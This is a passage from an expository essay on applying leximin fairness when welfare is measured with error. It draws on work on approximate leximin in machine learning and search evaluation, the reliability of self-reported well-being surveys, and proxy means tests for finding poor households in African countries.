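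Near-ties at the bottom are probably common in policy, because many choices don't affect the worst-off person. If neither the bus route nor the clinic affects the town's worst-off resident, the lowest welfare level is the same with both. An office that forecasts her welfare separately for each option might get 1.1 with the bus route and 0.9 with the clinic, and choose the bus route because of that difference alone. It can avoid this error by using a single estimate for her, or by leaving unaffected people out of the comparison, as separability allows.

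### An error that reaches the third group

In *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) applied leximin to machine-learning models. They used each group's error rate in place of its welfare, so the group with the highest error counts as the worst-off. Earlier work had used leximin for problems such as sharing network capacity, but as far as they knew, nobody had studied it in machine learning, which requires estimating the quantities that leximin compares.

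Their counterexample has three groups and two models. The developer may also use a mixture, which picks one of the models at random for each case. The table uses 0.2 percentage points for the small gap in their example.

| | Error for group 1 | Error for group 2 | Error for group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Model B | 50.2% | 0% | 50% |
| Half A, half B | 50.1% | 25% | 25% |

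Exact leximin selects model A, because any use of B raises group 1's error above 50%. Suppose the developer misestimates the lowest achievable maximum error as 50.1% instead of 50%. Mixtures with up to half of B become acceptable. The next step minimises the second-highest error, which is 25% with the equal mixture and 50% with A, so the developer chooses the equal mixture. A mistake of 0.1 percentage points about group 1 has raised group 3's error from 0 to 25%.

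Many people would prefer the mixture, because it halves group 2's error and leaves the total almost unchanged. But anyone who expected leximin to give group 3 an error near zero would be badly wrong. Likewise, a developer who finds the exact solution on a sample may get error rates very different from those of the exact solution for the whole population.

It would be natural to call a model approximately fair if each of its errors, sorted from highest to lowest, is at most $\alpha$ above the corresponding error in the exact solution. The mixture fails this test at the third position, although it resulted from a mistake no larger than $\alpha$. Diana and colleagues therefore replace the test with a stepwise one. After each step, they keep the models that come within a small slack of the best figure still achievable. A model $h$ is approximately fair if, for some choice of slacks, it satisfies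 at every position $j$

$$L_{(j)}(h) \le \min_{g \in H_{j-1}} L_{(j)}(g) + \varepsilon_j(h) + \alpha$$

Here $L_{(j)}(h)$ is the model's $j$th highest group error, $H_{j-1}$ is the set of models kept after the previous step, and the slack $\varepsilon_j(h)$ may differ between models but never exceeds $\alpha$. Model A passes with no slack, and the equal mixture passes with a slack of 0.1 points. The test now compares each later error with the lowest error among the models kept under the earlier slack, instead of with the exact solution's error.

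Diana and colleagues prove that if the sample contains enough people from every group, a model that passes the test on the sample will very probably pass it in the population. They also give an algorithm that is efficient for problems such as linear and logistic regression. The algorithm uses a version of the test that limits sums of the highest errors, and they don't know exactly how the two versions are related when $\alpha$ is above zero. Neither result guarantees that group 3's error will be near zero.

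### What counts as close to leximin

*Leximin Approximation* (Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple case to show why closeness is hard to define. Suppose the leximin choice gives three people (1, 2, 3) and an error of 10% is acceptable. Then (0.9, 1.8, 2.7) looks close enough, since each person gets 90% of their leximin level. But if (0.9, 1000, 1000) is also possible, then (0.9, 1.8, 2.7) is a very poor choice, because the other two people could have had 1000 each with the lowest level still at 0.9.

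One could instead require each position to reach 90% of the best level achievable when the lower positions are allowed their 10% error. The second position would then have to reach 900, so (1, 2, 3), the exact leximin choice, would fail. Hartman and colleagues avoid both problems by rejecting an option only if some alternative is substantially higher at one position and no lower at any position below it. With a 10% allowance, "substantially higher" means more than $1/0.9$ times as high. This rule accepts (1, 2, 3) and (0.9, 1000, 1000) but rejects (0.9, 1.8, 2.7).

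An option can pass this test and still be far from the exact choice, as Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024), in *Lexicographic Optimization*, illustrate with three options. Suppose the allowance is 0.1 points:

| Levels, from lowest to highest | Every position within 0.1 of leximin | Accepted by Hartman and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 10 | Yes (the leximin choice) | Yes |
| 0.9, 0.9, 9.9 | Yes | No |
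| 0.9, 5, 5 | No | Yes |

An agency needs the standard in the middle column to predict what each position will get, but the test in the last column is more useful for defending its choice against the alternatives.

All these definitions depend on the sizes of differences. An allowance of 0.1 points requires a common unit, and an allowance of 10% also requires a meaningful zero. A common ordinal scale has neither, so an agency that adopted leximin because it can compare only welfare levels cannot measure how close its choice is to leximin.

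Hartman and colleagues mainly studied errors in computation. Suppose two people share one unit of a resource. The best split is 0.5 each, but the computer calculates that the smallest share can be at most 0.49. A common algorithm then looks for anyone who can't get more than 0.49 while the other person gets at least 0.49. Either person could get 0.51, so the algorithm settles nobody's share and may never stop. Hartman and colleagues' algorithm always stops, and for any number of people, steps accurate to 90% give a result accurate to about 89% by their definition. *Fairly Wired* (2025) uses approximate leximin to divide electricity. Hartman, Aumann and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization*, start from a program that maximises total welfare and produce a lottery that is leximin in expected welfare. If the program is only approximately right, the lottery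 is approximately right by the same factor. These guarantees all take the welfare numbers as given.

### Noise that removes one option

An exact leximin choice is simple to justify because any alternative that raises one position must lower a worse-off position. Henzinger and colleagues relax this condition to require only that any alternative that raises some position by more than $\varepsilon$ lowers a worse-off position, even if only slightly. They prove that the options meeting this relaxed condition are exactly those a stepwise procedure can reach with a slack of up to $\varepsilon$ at each step.

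Noise much smaller than the slack can still make the procedure fail. In the original example, noise affects only one option. The table multiplies that example's numbers by ten and sets the slack at 0.1.

| Option | True levels | Estimated levels |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Q | 1.001, 8 | 0.999, 8 |
| R | 1.1, 2 | 1.1, 2 |

P should never pass, because Q is better at both positions. But R has the highest lowest level, 1.1, so the first step keeps only options whose lowest level is at least 1. An error of 0.002 has pushed Q just below that cutoff. With Q gone, P equals R at the second position and passes. The slack has moved the sudden jump to the edge of what the procedure accepts, where a small error can still change the result.

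A stricter condition survives noise of known size. It requires that any alternative that raises some position by more than $\varepsilon_1$ lowers a worse-off position by more than $\varepsilon_2$, so that the loss has to be noticeable too. Henzinger and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within $\delta$ of the truth, an option that meets this condition on the estimates with

$$\varepsilon_1 = \varepsilon - 2\delta, \qquad \varepsilon_2 = 2\delta$$

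meets the original tradeoff condition, with $\varepsilon$, on the true levels.

The constants come from comparing two estimates that can each be wrong by up to $\delta$, so their difference can be wrong by up to $2\delta$. A true gain of more than $\varepsilon$ therefore appears as an estimated gain of more than $\varepsilon - 2\delta$, and an estimated loss of more than $2\delta$ means there is a real loss. In the example, $\delta$ is 0.002, so the thresholds are 0.096 and 0.004. P now fails, because moving to Q raises the higher level by 6 and lowers the lower one by only 0.001. R, the true leximin choice, passes.

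Sometimes no option passes. For example, four budgets might give two groups welfare levels of (0, 6.2), (0.1, 5.8), (0.2, 5.4) and (0.3, 5), with $\delta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.4$, so that both thresholds are 0.2. Moving from any budget to the one listed before it raises the higher level by 0.4 and lowers the lower level by only 0.1, which rules out the last three. Moving from (0, 6.2) to (0.3, 5) raises the lowest level by 0.3 and takes nothing from anyone worse off than the group that gains, which rules out (0, 6.2). No budget is left because each loss of 0.1 is below the threshold, but three of them add up to 0.3, which is above it.

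Setting the slack to exactly 0.2 at every step does give an answer. The first step drops (0, 6.2), and the second picks (0.1, 5.8) for its higher second level. Henzinger and colleagues show that when this procedure makes a choice from noisy estimates, it could have made the same choice from the true levels, with slacks between $\varepsilon - 2\delta$ and $\varepsilon + 2\delta$ that may differ between options. This guarantee is weak because the mistaken choice of P also satisfies it. Removing an option that wasn't chosen can also change the answer. Without (0.3, 5), the first step keeps (0, 6.2), which then wins.

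An agency also needs to know $\delta$, and normal noise has no upper limit. With 100 people and two options there are 200 estimates, and $\delta$ must be about 3.7 standard deviations to have a 95% chance of covering all their errors. The noise in the earlier example had a standard deviation of about 1.2, so $2\delta$ would be about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which makes the condition useless. The condition is more practical for large groups. A developer who compares two models on ten groups, with 100,000 test cases in each, could set $\delta$ at about half a percentage point.

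### When a small enough error is harmless

With models A and B fixed, a smaller mistake has less effect. If the developer misestimates the highest error by 0.01 points instead of 0.1, the mixture can contain at most 5% of B, and group 3's error is 2.5%. Abernethy and colleagues call a set of possible outcomes stable if making the error at each step small enough brings the result as close as one likes to the exact leximin levels. They prove that any set formed by mixing finitely many options is stable.

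When a set has curved edges, even a small tolerance can lead to a large error. In one of the paper's examples, the leximin choice is (0, 0, 1), but with any tolerance $\varepsilon$ below 1 the stepwise procedure can return $(-\varepsilon^2, \varepsilon/2, 3/4)$, so the third level can be a quarter of a point too low however small the tolerance is.

We can't tell from stability alone how small an error has to be. In the example with models A and B, group 3's error is 250 times the mistake about group 1. If B were worse for group 1 by 0.02 points instead of 0.2, the ratio would be 2,500.

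Slack at the first step can't lower the second-lowest level much, because accepting a slightly lower minimum only widens the choice at the next step. Serious losses from slack start at the third-lowest level. Noise in the welfare levels can cause a serious loss at the second-lowest, as when it led the agency to choose (2, 3) over (2, 8).

Abernethy and colleagues also study a way to approximate leximin without steps, which is to choose the option with the smallest value of

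$$\sum_i e^{-c w_i}$$

When $c$ is large, the lowest level dominates the sum. As $c$ grows, the two lowest positions quickly get close to their leximin levels or above them, though later positions can stay well below theirs until $c$ is enormous. A moderate $c$ may suit an agency better than a huge one, because it gives the worst-off strong but not absolute priority, and a small error can reverse the choice only if the sums are nearly equal. In the choice between (0, 1) and (0.01, 0.01), for example, the sum favours (0, 1) until $c$ exceeds about 69. The agency has to choose $c$ to suit its unit of welfare.

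Some newer work doesn't allow for error. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), a paper on fairness between groups in machine learning, defines its leximin solution by exact maximisation at every step.

### Evidence from search systems

The counterexamples prove what errors of a given size can do, but their numbers are invented, so they don't show how often real choices are this fragile. Some evidence comes from research on search engines. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (Diaz, 2024) used leximin to compare systems by how well they answer each query, starting with the query each one handles worst. The data came from 24 sets of systems entered in TREC, a series of public tests of search technology, and from three recommendation tasks.

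Exact ties at the bottom are common here, because most systems fail completely on at least one query and score zero. In one TREC task from 2021, 83% of entries tied when Diaz compared them by their worst score alone. In another, with 110 entries, comparing worst scores left 54 tied, while leximin left only 2. Leximin also ranked systems quite differently from the average score. One system fell from 6th place to 36th, another fell from 16th to 44th, and a third rose from 31st to 9th.

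When many scores are zero, leximin first compares how many zeros, or failures, each system has. A system that fails on three queries beats one that fails on four, however good their other results are. The choice of test queries can therefore change the ranking. Suppose one system fails on 8% of all possible queries and another on 12%, and a test uses 50 queries. If their failures are independent, the worse system will fail on fewer test queries about one time in five.

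Diaz acknowledges that sampling queries makes worst-case comparisons uncertain, and suggests smoothing leximin by comparing averages of $k$ neighbouring positions instead of single positions. With $k = 1$ this is ordinary leximin, and with $k$ equal to the number of queries it is the average. On the task with 110 entries, the ranking changed gradually from the leximin ranking to the average ranking as $k$ increased. Smoothing weakens the priority for the worst-off. With $k = 2$, for example, it ranks (0, 0.25, 0.25) above (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Diaz did not measure how often a new sample of queries would reorder the systems, which would be the most useful figure here.

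Leximin-style comparisons can still cope with incomplete data in practice. In *Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation*, Diaz, Ekstrand and Mitra (2023) compared rankings of search results by how far down the list the last relevant item comes, then the one before it, and so on. When some relevance labels were missing, this method was more stable than existing measures of whether a system finds every relevant item. The result may not carry over to welfare estimates, because noise affects all of them, whereas a missing label leaves the other labels correct.

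## Surveys of how people report their welfare

The noise in a welfare estimate depends on its source. The most direct source is a survey that asks people how satisfied they are with their lives or how they feel. Fabian et al. (2024) list three assumptions that researchers usually make about the answers: people treat every step on the scale as the same size, different people use the scale in the same way, and each person keeps using it in the same way over time. Leximin uses only the order of welfare levels, so it can often do without equal steps, but it does need different people to use the scale in the same way.

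### Asking the same people twice

Krueger and Schkade (2007), in *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures*, questioned 229 employed women in Texas on two Thursdays, two weeks apart. The women chose one of four answers to a standard question about how satisfied they were with life as a whole. They also divided the previous day into episodes and rated how they had felt in each. Krueger and Schkade used these ratings to calculate net affect, the average strength of good feelings minus that of bad ones, weighted by the length of each episode. The correlation between the two interviews was 0.59 for life satisfaction, 0.64 for net affect and 0.96 for household income.

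The figure of 0.59 is the reliability of the answers only if the women's true satisfaction didn't change and the errors in the two interviews were unrelated. If lives do change, and the answers are equally noisy both times, then

$$\text{correlation between interviews} = \text{reliability} \times \text{correlation of true welfare}$$

Answers to a single welfare question asked twice, a year apart, usually correlate at around 0.5. Two interviews alone can't show whether the question has a reliability of 0.5 and true welfare didn't change, or whether it has a reliability of 0.7 and true welfare correlates at about 0.71 from one year to the next.

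Krueger and Schkade cite a 1976 study in which answers to single questions about life satisfaction, asked twice an hour apart, correlated at only 0.40 to 0.66. Few lives change much in an hour, so most of the disagreement between answers must be noise. Some of it comes from passing moods, which the weather or finding a dime can alter. Combining several questions helps reduce this noise. One study of a five-question satisfaction scale found a correlation of 0.84 after a month, although another found only 0.50 after ten weeks.

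The women in Texas did different things on the two days they described. Krueger and Schkade calculated that similarities in how the women spent their time explained only about 1% of the agreement in net affect between the two days, so nearly all of the agreement came from lasting differences between the women. Some may have been happier than others whatever they were doing, but the same pattern would appear if some habitually gave higher scores.

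### Scale use as a shift and a stretch

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, describe each person's scale use with two numbers. The shift, $\alpha_i$, is how many points higher or lower than average the person's answers tend to be. The stretch, $\beta_i$, is how widely the person spreads them out. On a scale from 0 to 100,

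$$\text{answer}_i = 60 + \alpha_i + \beta_i\,(w_i - 60) + \text{noise}$$

Here $w_i$ is the average answer people would give if they were all in person $i$'s situation. Someone with typical scale use has a shift of 0 and a stretch of 1. The number 60 is an estimate of the point on the scale around which people's answers spread out or bunch together.

Researchers can't work out the shift and stretch from answers about welfare, because people's lives differ as well as their scale use. Benjamin and colleagues therefore asked 18 calibration questions, which are meant to have the same true answer for everybody. Nine were visual, such as how dark a circle is or how curvy a line is. For the other nine, people had to imagine themselves in a situation, such as having a good or bad memory. If two people look at the same circle and one rates its darkness 12 and the other 45, the difference comes from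 scale use or noise.

Suppose Kofi and Lena rate two circles and then their own lives, without noise.

| | Average person's rating | Kofi's rating | Lena's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale circle | 30 | 12 | 45 |
| Dark circle | 80 | 82 | 75 |
| Satisfaction with own life | | 40 | 45 |

Lena gave her life the same rating as the pale circle, which the average person rates at 30, so she is at 30 on the common scale. Kofi's 40 is four-tenths of the way from his rating of the pale circle to his rating of the dark one. The average person rates the dark circle at 80, so Kofi is at 50 on the common scale. Lena should therefore get the grant, although an office that used the raw answers would treat Kofi as worse off because he gave his life the lower number.

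Kofi has a shift of −6 and a stretch of 1.4, while Lena has a shift of 3 and a stretch of 0.6. Differences this large are common. In a sample of 3,358 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an American website for small paid tasks, the shift had a standard deviation of 7.9 points, and 95% of stretches fell between about 0.4 and 1.6. When many of them answered again, typically seven weeks later, about 55% of the variation in the shift and 89% of the variation in the stretch persisted, so repeating a survey won't remove these differences.

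The correction assumes that people who bunch their ratings of circles also bunch their ratings of their lives. The direct evidence is modest. People's average ratings of the visual questions correlated at only 0.12 with their average ratings of their own well-being. The correlation was higher for the imagined situations, at 0.39, but people may have filled in missing details from their own lives, which would inflate it. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three-fifths of the variation in scale use is common to all the topics they studied.

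Height and weight provide a more convincing test, because they have true values. People rated how tall they were from 0 to 100 and separately gave their height in feet and inches. The standardised slope relating the rating to the measurement rose from 0.49 before adjustment to 0.85 after it. For weight, it rose from 0.40 to 0.91. The slope would be 1 if noise and scale use were the only problems.

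### What the correction changes for groups and individuals

Benjamin and colleagues compared groups before and after adjusting for scale use, holding other characteristics constant. The table shows some of the differences, in points.

| Comparison | Life satisfaction, before → after | Freedom from anxiety, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Married, compared with unmarried | 9.7 → 8.9 | 4.7 → 3.1 |
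| College graduates, compared with others | 2.1 → 1.3 | 3.3 → 2.2 |
| Each step up in religious attendance | 1.9 → 1.6 | 1.8 → 0.9 |
| Unemployed, compared with full-time workers | −8.3 → −9.2 | −7.7 → −7.0 |

The groups use the scale in much the same way near 70 but differ more near 55. Average life satisfaction was about 67 and average freedom from anxiety about 54, so the adjustment matters more for anxiety. It does not reverse any of the gaps in the table, so ranking these groups by their averages would give the same order with or without it.

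Individuals' answers are harder to correct because most differences in scale use are within groups. The personal characteristics in the survey explained only 7% of the variation in the shift and 14% in the stretch. Researchers could instead use each person's own calibration answers, but even with 18 questions, the estimate of a person's stretch has a typical standard error of 0.27. If Lena's true stretch is 0.6, an estimate one standard error too low would put her at about 5, and an equally large error in the other direction would put her at about 39. Dividing by 0.6 also increases the noise in her answer from around 16 points to 27.

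Benjamin and colleagues therefore don't recommend correcting individuals' answers, and their methods estimate averages and other statistics for groups. Leximin makes the problem worse because an agency that corrected everyone's answers and then picked the lowest result would often pick someone whose stretch it had underestimated, a form of the winner's curse.

Noise adds more variance to a single answer than differences in how people use the scale do. Adjusting for both removed nearly 60% of the variance in reported life satisfaction. Benjamin and colleagues attribute roughly four-fifths of such reductions to noise, so by that estimate scale use accounts for about an eighth of the variance in the original answers. That share would grow if each person answered several times.

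In November 2025 The Unjournal, which publishes expert evaluations of research, released two reports on the paper. Both evaluators, Alberto Prati and Caspar Kaiser, praised the framework. Prati's main objection was that a real survey might have room for only two or three calibration questions, and it was unclear how well the method would work with so few. Kaiser wanted more diverse and reliable samples, and direct comparisons with existing corrections. The authors replied that they wouldn't answer point by point yet because a revised paper was on its way, but that they would consider how few questions are enough. The revision will add data from a large representative sample. Prati's objection is especially serious for correcting individual answers, since even 18 questions are too few for Lena.

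### Unequal steps on the scale

Even if everyone used the scale alike, the step from 2 to 3 might represent a larger change in welfare than the step from 8 to 9. The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued in 2019 that this undermines most research on happiness. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026) summarises their argument as the claim that changing the spacing of the answers, while keeping their order, can reverse virtually any finding from such scales.

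Suppose two people in group A both answer 5, while two people in group B answer 2 and 9. Group B has the higher average, 5.5 against 5. But if the steps near the top of the scale are so small that an answer of 9 should count as 7, B's average falls to 4.5 and A's is higher. We can't tell from the answers which spacing is right.

Leximin prefers A's levels to B's in both cases, since the lowest level is 5 in A and 2 in B. Changing the spacing in the same way for everyone doesn't affect leximin's ranking, just as taking the square root of every welfare number didn't in the earlier example. But the ranking can depend on the spacing if an agency averages several answers from each person. Someone who answers 2 one week and 9 the next may then rank above or below someone who answers 5 both times. Ranking groups by their averages has the same problem. Medians avoid it because changing the spacing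 doesn't change which answer is in the middle.

Bond and Lang also pointed out that people who give the same answer may differ in welfare. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that a finer scale gave almost the same regression results as an 11-point one, so these differences may matter little for studies of averages. They matter more for leximin, because everyone who answers 0 ties for last place, even if one of them is much worse off than the rest.

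Several papers have replied to Bond and Lang. Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik showed in 2023 that changing the spacing of the scale can reverse a regression result only if the relationship runs one way on some parts of the scale and the other way on others. If unemployed people are more likely than employed people to answer 2 or less, 3 or less, and so on at every cut-off, no spacing can make the unemployed the more satisfied group. Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer proposed using response times. People tend to answer faster when their feelings are far from the boundary between two answers, so response times give some information about differences among people who choose the same number.

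Kaiser and Lepinteur themselves replied by measuring how uneven the steps are. They asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to place the answers from 0 to 10 along a line, spaced to match how they had understood the scale when rating their lives. They measured unevenness as the standard deviation of the ten gaps divided by its largest possible value. The measure is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole line.

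Among the 883 people who passed checks of attention and understanding, average unevenness was 0.17, and about 36% said they had meant the gaps to be equal. Kaiser and Lepinteur call this unevenness mild, but it means that the gaps, which average 1 point, have a standard deviation of about half a point. In an earlier version, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) used four methods on a British sample and found average unevenness of about 0.11 to 0.15. The methods gave fairly similar estimates of how uneven the gaps were but different estimates of which gaps were larger.

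They then recalculated published results. The 2026 version covers over 40,000 estimates from more than 80 papers, most of them on well-being. Some spacing of the steps can reverse the direction of about 60% of the well-being estimates. That share falls to about 25% (20% in the 2025 version) if the steps are no more uneven than people reported. Among the estimates on which the papers based their conclusions, almost none that were statistically significant at the 5% level could reverse under a plausible spacing. Bond and Lang were therefore right that reversals are possible, but the danger to well-supported findings about direction is much smaller than their argument suggests. Comparisons of size are less secure. For example, the income that would make up for being unemployed varies substantially even with mildly uneven steps.

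These recalculations apply the same spacing to everyone, but leximin is vulnerable to differences between people. Kaiser and Lepinteur also found such differences. How uneven the spacing was varied from person to person, and characteristics such as education explained less than 6% of the variation. If two people each have the average unevenness but their gaps vary without any shared pattern, then by a rough calculation one person's 3 represents higher welfare than the other's 4 about one time in five.

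The task fixed the ends of the line, so even that assumes everyone means the same thing by 0 and 10. In *A Happy Probability*, Plant points out that there is no logical limit to how happy someone could be, so it isn't obvious what 10 out of 10 means. Plant still tentatively defends treating people's answers as comparable, arguing that people settle on a shared reading of the ends of the scale. If they have different limits in mind, those differences add to the differences in spacing.

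### Adaptation to lasting hardship

After a major life event, people's reported well-being tends to return part of the way to its earlier level. Researchers usually conclude that feelings recover, but Benjamin and colleagues note that people may instead have changed how they use the scale.

Suppose Marta and Nils have the same painful illness. Marta fell ill last month and reports a life satisfaction of 35 out of 100. Nils has been ill for ten years and reports 65. Based on these answers, leximin gives priority to Marta. This is an error if Nils feels as bad as Marta but has lowered his standards for what counts as 65. Calibration questions, such as asking him to rate the darkness of a circle, might reveal the error if he now uses scales differently in general. They won't reveal it if only his idea of a satisfactory life has changed, because he will still rate the circle as he always did.

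Some evidence suggests that standards change across whole countries. The Wellbeing Research Centre's *Dr Alberto Prati* page quotes a *Financial Times* report on research that adjusted for such changes by using people's answers about whether they were doing better than in the past. After this adjustment, life satisfaction kept rising with national income, even in countries as rich as the United States. The method relies on people's memories of their past lives, which may also be wrong.

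Nils may really feel better than he did, but Sen argued that even real satisfaction can be a poor guide to welfare. In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), he wrote about people in entrenched deprivation, such as beggars and landless labourers, who learn to take pleasure in small mercies and stop wanting what they have no chance of getting. A measure based on satisfaction or desire will then hide how badly off they are. Elsewhere he cited a health survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. About half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but hardly any of the widows did, although widows were a particularly deprived group.

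If Sen is right, satisfaction surveys will tend to miss the people leximin is meant to help. Better surveys wouldn't solve the problem, because people may already be reporting their feelings accurately. An agency would also have to measure things such as health, nutrition or freedom.

On the opposing view, people who report being satisfied may be right about how their lives are going. Many people find ways to live well with an illness or disability, and healthy people may overestimate how bad it is. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has objected to dismissing disabled people's satisfaction as mere adaptation, because those who dismiss it may be assuming from the start that disability makes a life worse. An agency that overrides Nils's answer claims to know better than he does how his life is going.

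The widows' answers don't settle the dispute. The survey is evidence that people can be wrong about their health, because a doctor can check whether someone is ill, but nobody can check satisfaction in the same way. It seems reasonable to trust reports more when they come from people who have known both conditions. Nils remembers being healthy, whereas someone who has always been poor, among equally poor people, has less to compare with. Even so, whether Nils is better off than Marta depends partly on whether welfare consists of how people feel, which no survey can determine.

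### Individuals and groups

Surveys are much better at comparing groups than individuals, because noise largely cancels out in averages. In Krueger and Schkade's study, the women's average net affect during each of more than 20 activities, such as commuting, eating and exercising, correlated at 0.96 between the two days. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that noise alone gives a single answer about life satisfaction a margin of error of about 35 points in either direction, which covers most of the scale. The average for a random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of less than 2 points.

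A larger sample doesn't remove differences in how groups use the rating scale. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that scale use alone makes married people's ratings of their freedom from anxiety about 1.6 points higher than those of similar unmarried people.

Knowing which group is worse off is also little help in judging any one member's welfare. After adjustment, unemployed people were about 7 to 9 points less satisfied than similar people in full-time work, but true life satisfaction had a standard deviation of about 17 points across the sample. If satisfaction within each group is normally distributed with that standard deviation, a randomly chosen unemployed person is less satisfied than a randomly chosen full-time worker only a little over 60% of the time.

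The people in these studies had no reason to give a low answer. Krueger and Schkade paid each woman $150 for completing both interviews, whatever she reported. If an agency gave grants to the people who reported the lowest satisfaction, applicants would have a good reason to answer 0, and they could also learn to distort their answers to calibration questions. An agency that hands out money therefore has a strong reason to rank people by things it can check, such as housing and possessions, even if these are less direct evidence of how people's lives are going.

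## Field studies of finding the poorest households

Rich countries can check people's incomes against tax records. In poorer countries, many people farm for themselves or work informally, so the government has no record of what they earn. In these countries, economists usually judge how poor a household is by its consumption per person, the value of what it eats, buys and uses. Measuring consumption takes a long interview (about three hours per household in one national survey in Togo), so governments measure it for a sample and predict it for everyone else. Field studies test how well these predictions identify the poorest households.

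### How a proxy means test works

The most common method is the proxy means test. *A Poor Means Test?* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2016) describes the usual steps.

1. Interviewers measure consumption in a sample of households. They also note traits that an official could easily check, such as the size of the household, the material of the floor and roof, the cooking fuel, and the education of the head of the household.
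2. Statisticians fit a regression, an equation that gives each trait a weight so as to predict the logarithm of consumption per person as closely as possible.
3. Officials record the same traits for everyone who might receive help. The equation turns these traits into a score, which is the household's predicted consumption.
4. Households with scores below a cut-off receive the benefit. The cut-off can be a fixed poverty line, or the agency can take a fixed share of households, such as the 20% with the lowest scores.

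Suppose the equation starts at $3.00 per person a day, takes off a compounding 7% for each member after the first and adds 30% for a cement floor. Rosa and Samuel each head a household of five with an earth floor, so the equation estimates $2.24 per person for both. If Rosa's family actually lives on $1.40 per person and Samuel's on $3.60, an official who sees only these traits cannot tell which family is poorer.

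### Why the poorest look better off than they are

Let $y$ be the logarithm of a household's consumption per person, $\hat{y}$ its predicted value and $e$ the part that the traits don't explain, so that $y = \hat{y} + e$. In the sample used to fit the equation, $e$ is uncorrelated with $\hat{y}$, which means that

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat{y}) + \mathrm{Var}(e), \qquad R^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{y})}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

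$R^2$ is the share of the variation in $y$ that the traits explain. Unless they explain all of it, the predictions are less spread out than the truth. If $y$ and $\hat{y}$ are normally distributed around a mean of $m$, the average prediction for households whose true value is $y$ is

$$E[\hat{y} \mid y] = m + R^2 (y - m)$$

In the African data that Brown and colleagues used, $R^2$ averaged 0.53, which is typical of such tests. The poorest fifth of a normal distribution is on average 1.40 standard deviations below the mean, so at this $R^2$ their predictions would average only 0.74 below it. If the standard deviation of $y$ is 0.7, their predicted consumption is nearly 60% too high.

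This resembles deliberate shrinkage, but it is a by-product of the regression. It is also the reverse of the winner's curse, because the regression's predictions are too high for the households that are actually poorest but about right on average for the households with the lowest scores.

The narrower spread causes errors when an agency compares predictions with a fixed poverty line, because too few of them fall below it. Like equal shrinkage, it doesn't by itself change the ranking. The ranking goes wrong because the score omits $e$, so it doesn't reflect that Rosa's family is much poorer than Samuel's.

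### Nine African countries

Brown and colleagues tested the method with household surveys from Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Ghana, Malawi, Mali, Niger, Nigeria, Tanzania and Uganda. In each country they counted the poorest 20% by measured consumption as poor. The average errors in the logarithms of consumption imply that predictions for these households were too high by between 45% (Burkina Faso) and 106% (Mali). Errors for individual households vary much more than these country averages.

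The error rates depend on how the agency sets the cut-off. The table gives population-weighted averages across the nine countries. Exclusion error is the share of poor people the test misses, and inclusion error is the share of those selected who aren't poor. If the agency selects exactly 20% of people, the two rates are equal, because each poor person it misses leaves a place for someone who isn't poor.

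| Version of the test | Exclusion error, fixed poverty line | Inclusion error, fixed poverty line | Either error, lowest-scoring 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regression | 81% | 48% | 51% |
| Nearly twice as many traits | 64% | 36% | 46% |
| Quantile regression | 19% | 62% | 51% |
| Regression on poor households only | 0.4% | 78% | 66% |

With the standard regression and a fixed line, only 8% of people were classified as poor, instead of 20%. In Mali only one household scored below the line, and it was not poor. Quantile regression lowers the predictions because it predicts the level of consumption that only a fifth of households with given traits fall below, rather than their average. Many more people then score below the line, and exclusion falls from 81% to 19%. But if the agency selects the lowest-scoring 20%, the error is 51% with either method. Quantile regression therefore corrects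 the predicted level of consumption but does not improve the ranking of households, which leximin depends on.

These percentages are easy to misread. *Reaching Poor People* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2017), a summary for general readers, reports that the tests count 40% of nonpoor households as poor, but the working paper's figures imply only about 5%. Roughly half of the people selected weren't poor, but the tests selected so few people that these were a small share of all nonpoor people.

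Brown and colleagues then simulated cash payments. Each scheme had a budget that would have ended poverty if the agency had known everyone's consumption. They measured the results by the poverty rate and by the Watts index, which averages each person's proportional shortfall from the poverty line and gives extra weight to the poorest.

| Who receives the payments | Poverty rate | Watts index |
|---|---|---|
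| Nobody | 20.0% | 0.067 |
| Everyone, equally | 17.1% | 0.052 |
| Children under 14, up to three per household | 17.0% | 0.052 |
| Households selected by the standard test | 16.3% | 0.048 |
| Households selected with quantile regression | 15.5% | 0.041 |

The standard test did only slightly better than paying for children or paying everyone, and it did worse once the scores were out of date. In the five countries with repeated surveys, payments based on scores one or two years old left 18.9% of people poor, while payments for children left 16.8%. Real programmes often use even older scores. The journal version, *A poor means test?* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2018), concludes that none of the methods cut poverty by much more than a quarter, and that the prevailing ones are especially bad at reaching the poorest.

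Leximin favours equal payments more strongly than these averages do. The budget could give everyone about 5% of the poverty line, or give about 65% of it to each of the 8% of people selected by the standard test. If the test misses the worst-off household, the larger payments leave the lowest level of welfare unchanged, whereas equal payments raise it a little. Under leximin, that small rise outweighs everything the larger payments would achieve. Someone who finds this too extreme can use the Watts index instead, though even by that measure equal payments did better than the standard test in four of the nine countries.

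### Phone records in Togo

A proxy means test needs a recent list of households and their traits, which Togo did not have when the COVID-19 pandemic began. Its government had created an emergency cash programme, Novissi, and wanted to extend it to the poorest people in the 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest administrative units. Researchers chose the cantons using wealth estimates from satellite images. They then surveyed a sample of phone users and trained a machine-learning model to predict people's poverty from their phone records.

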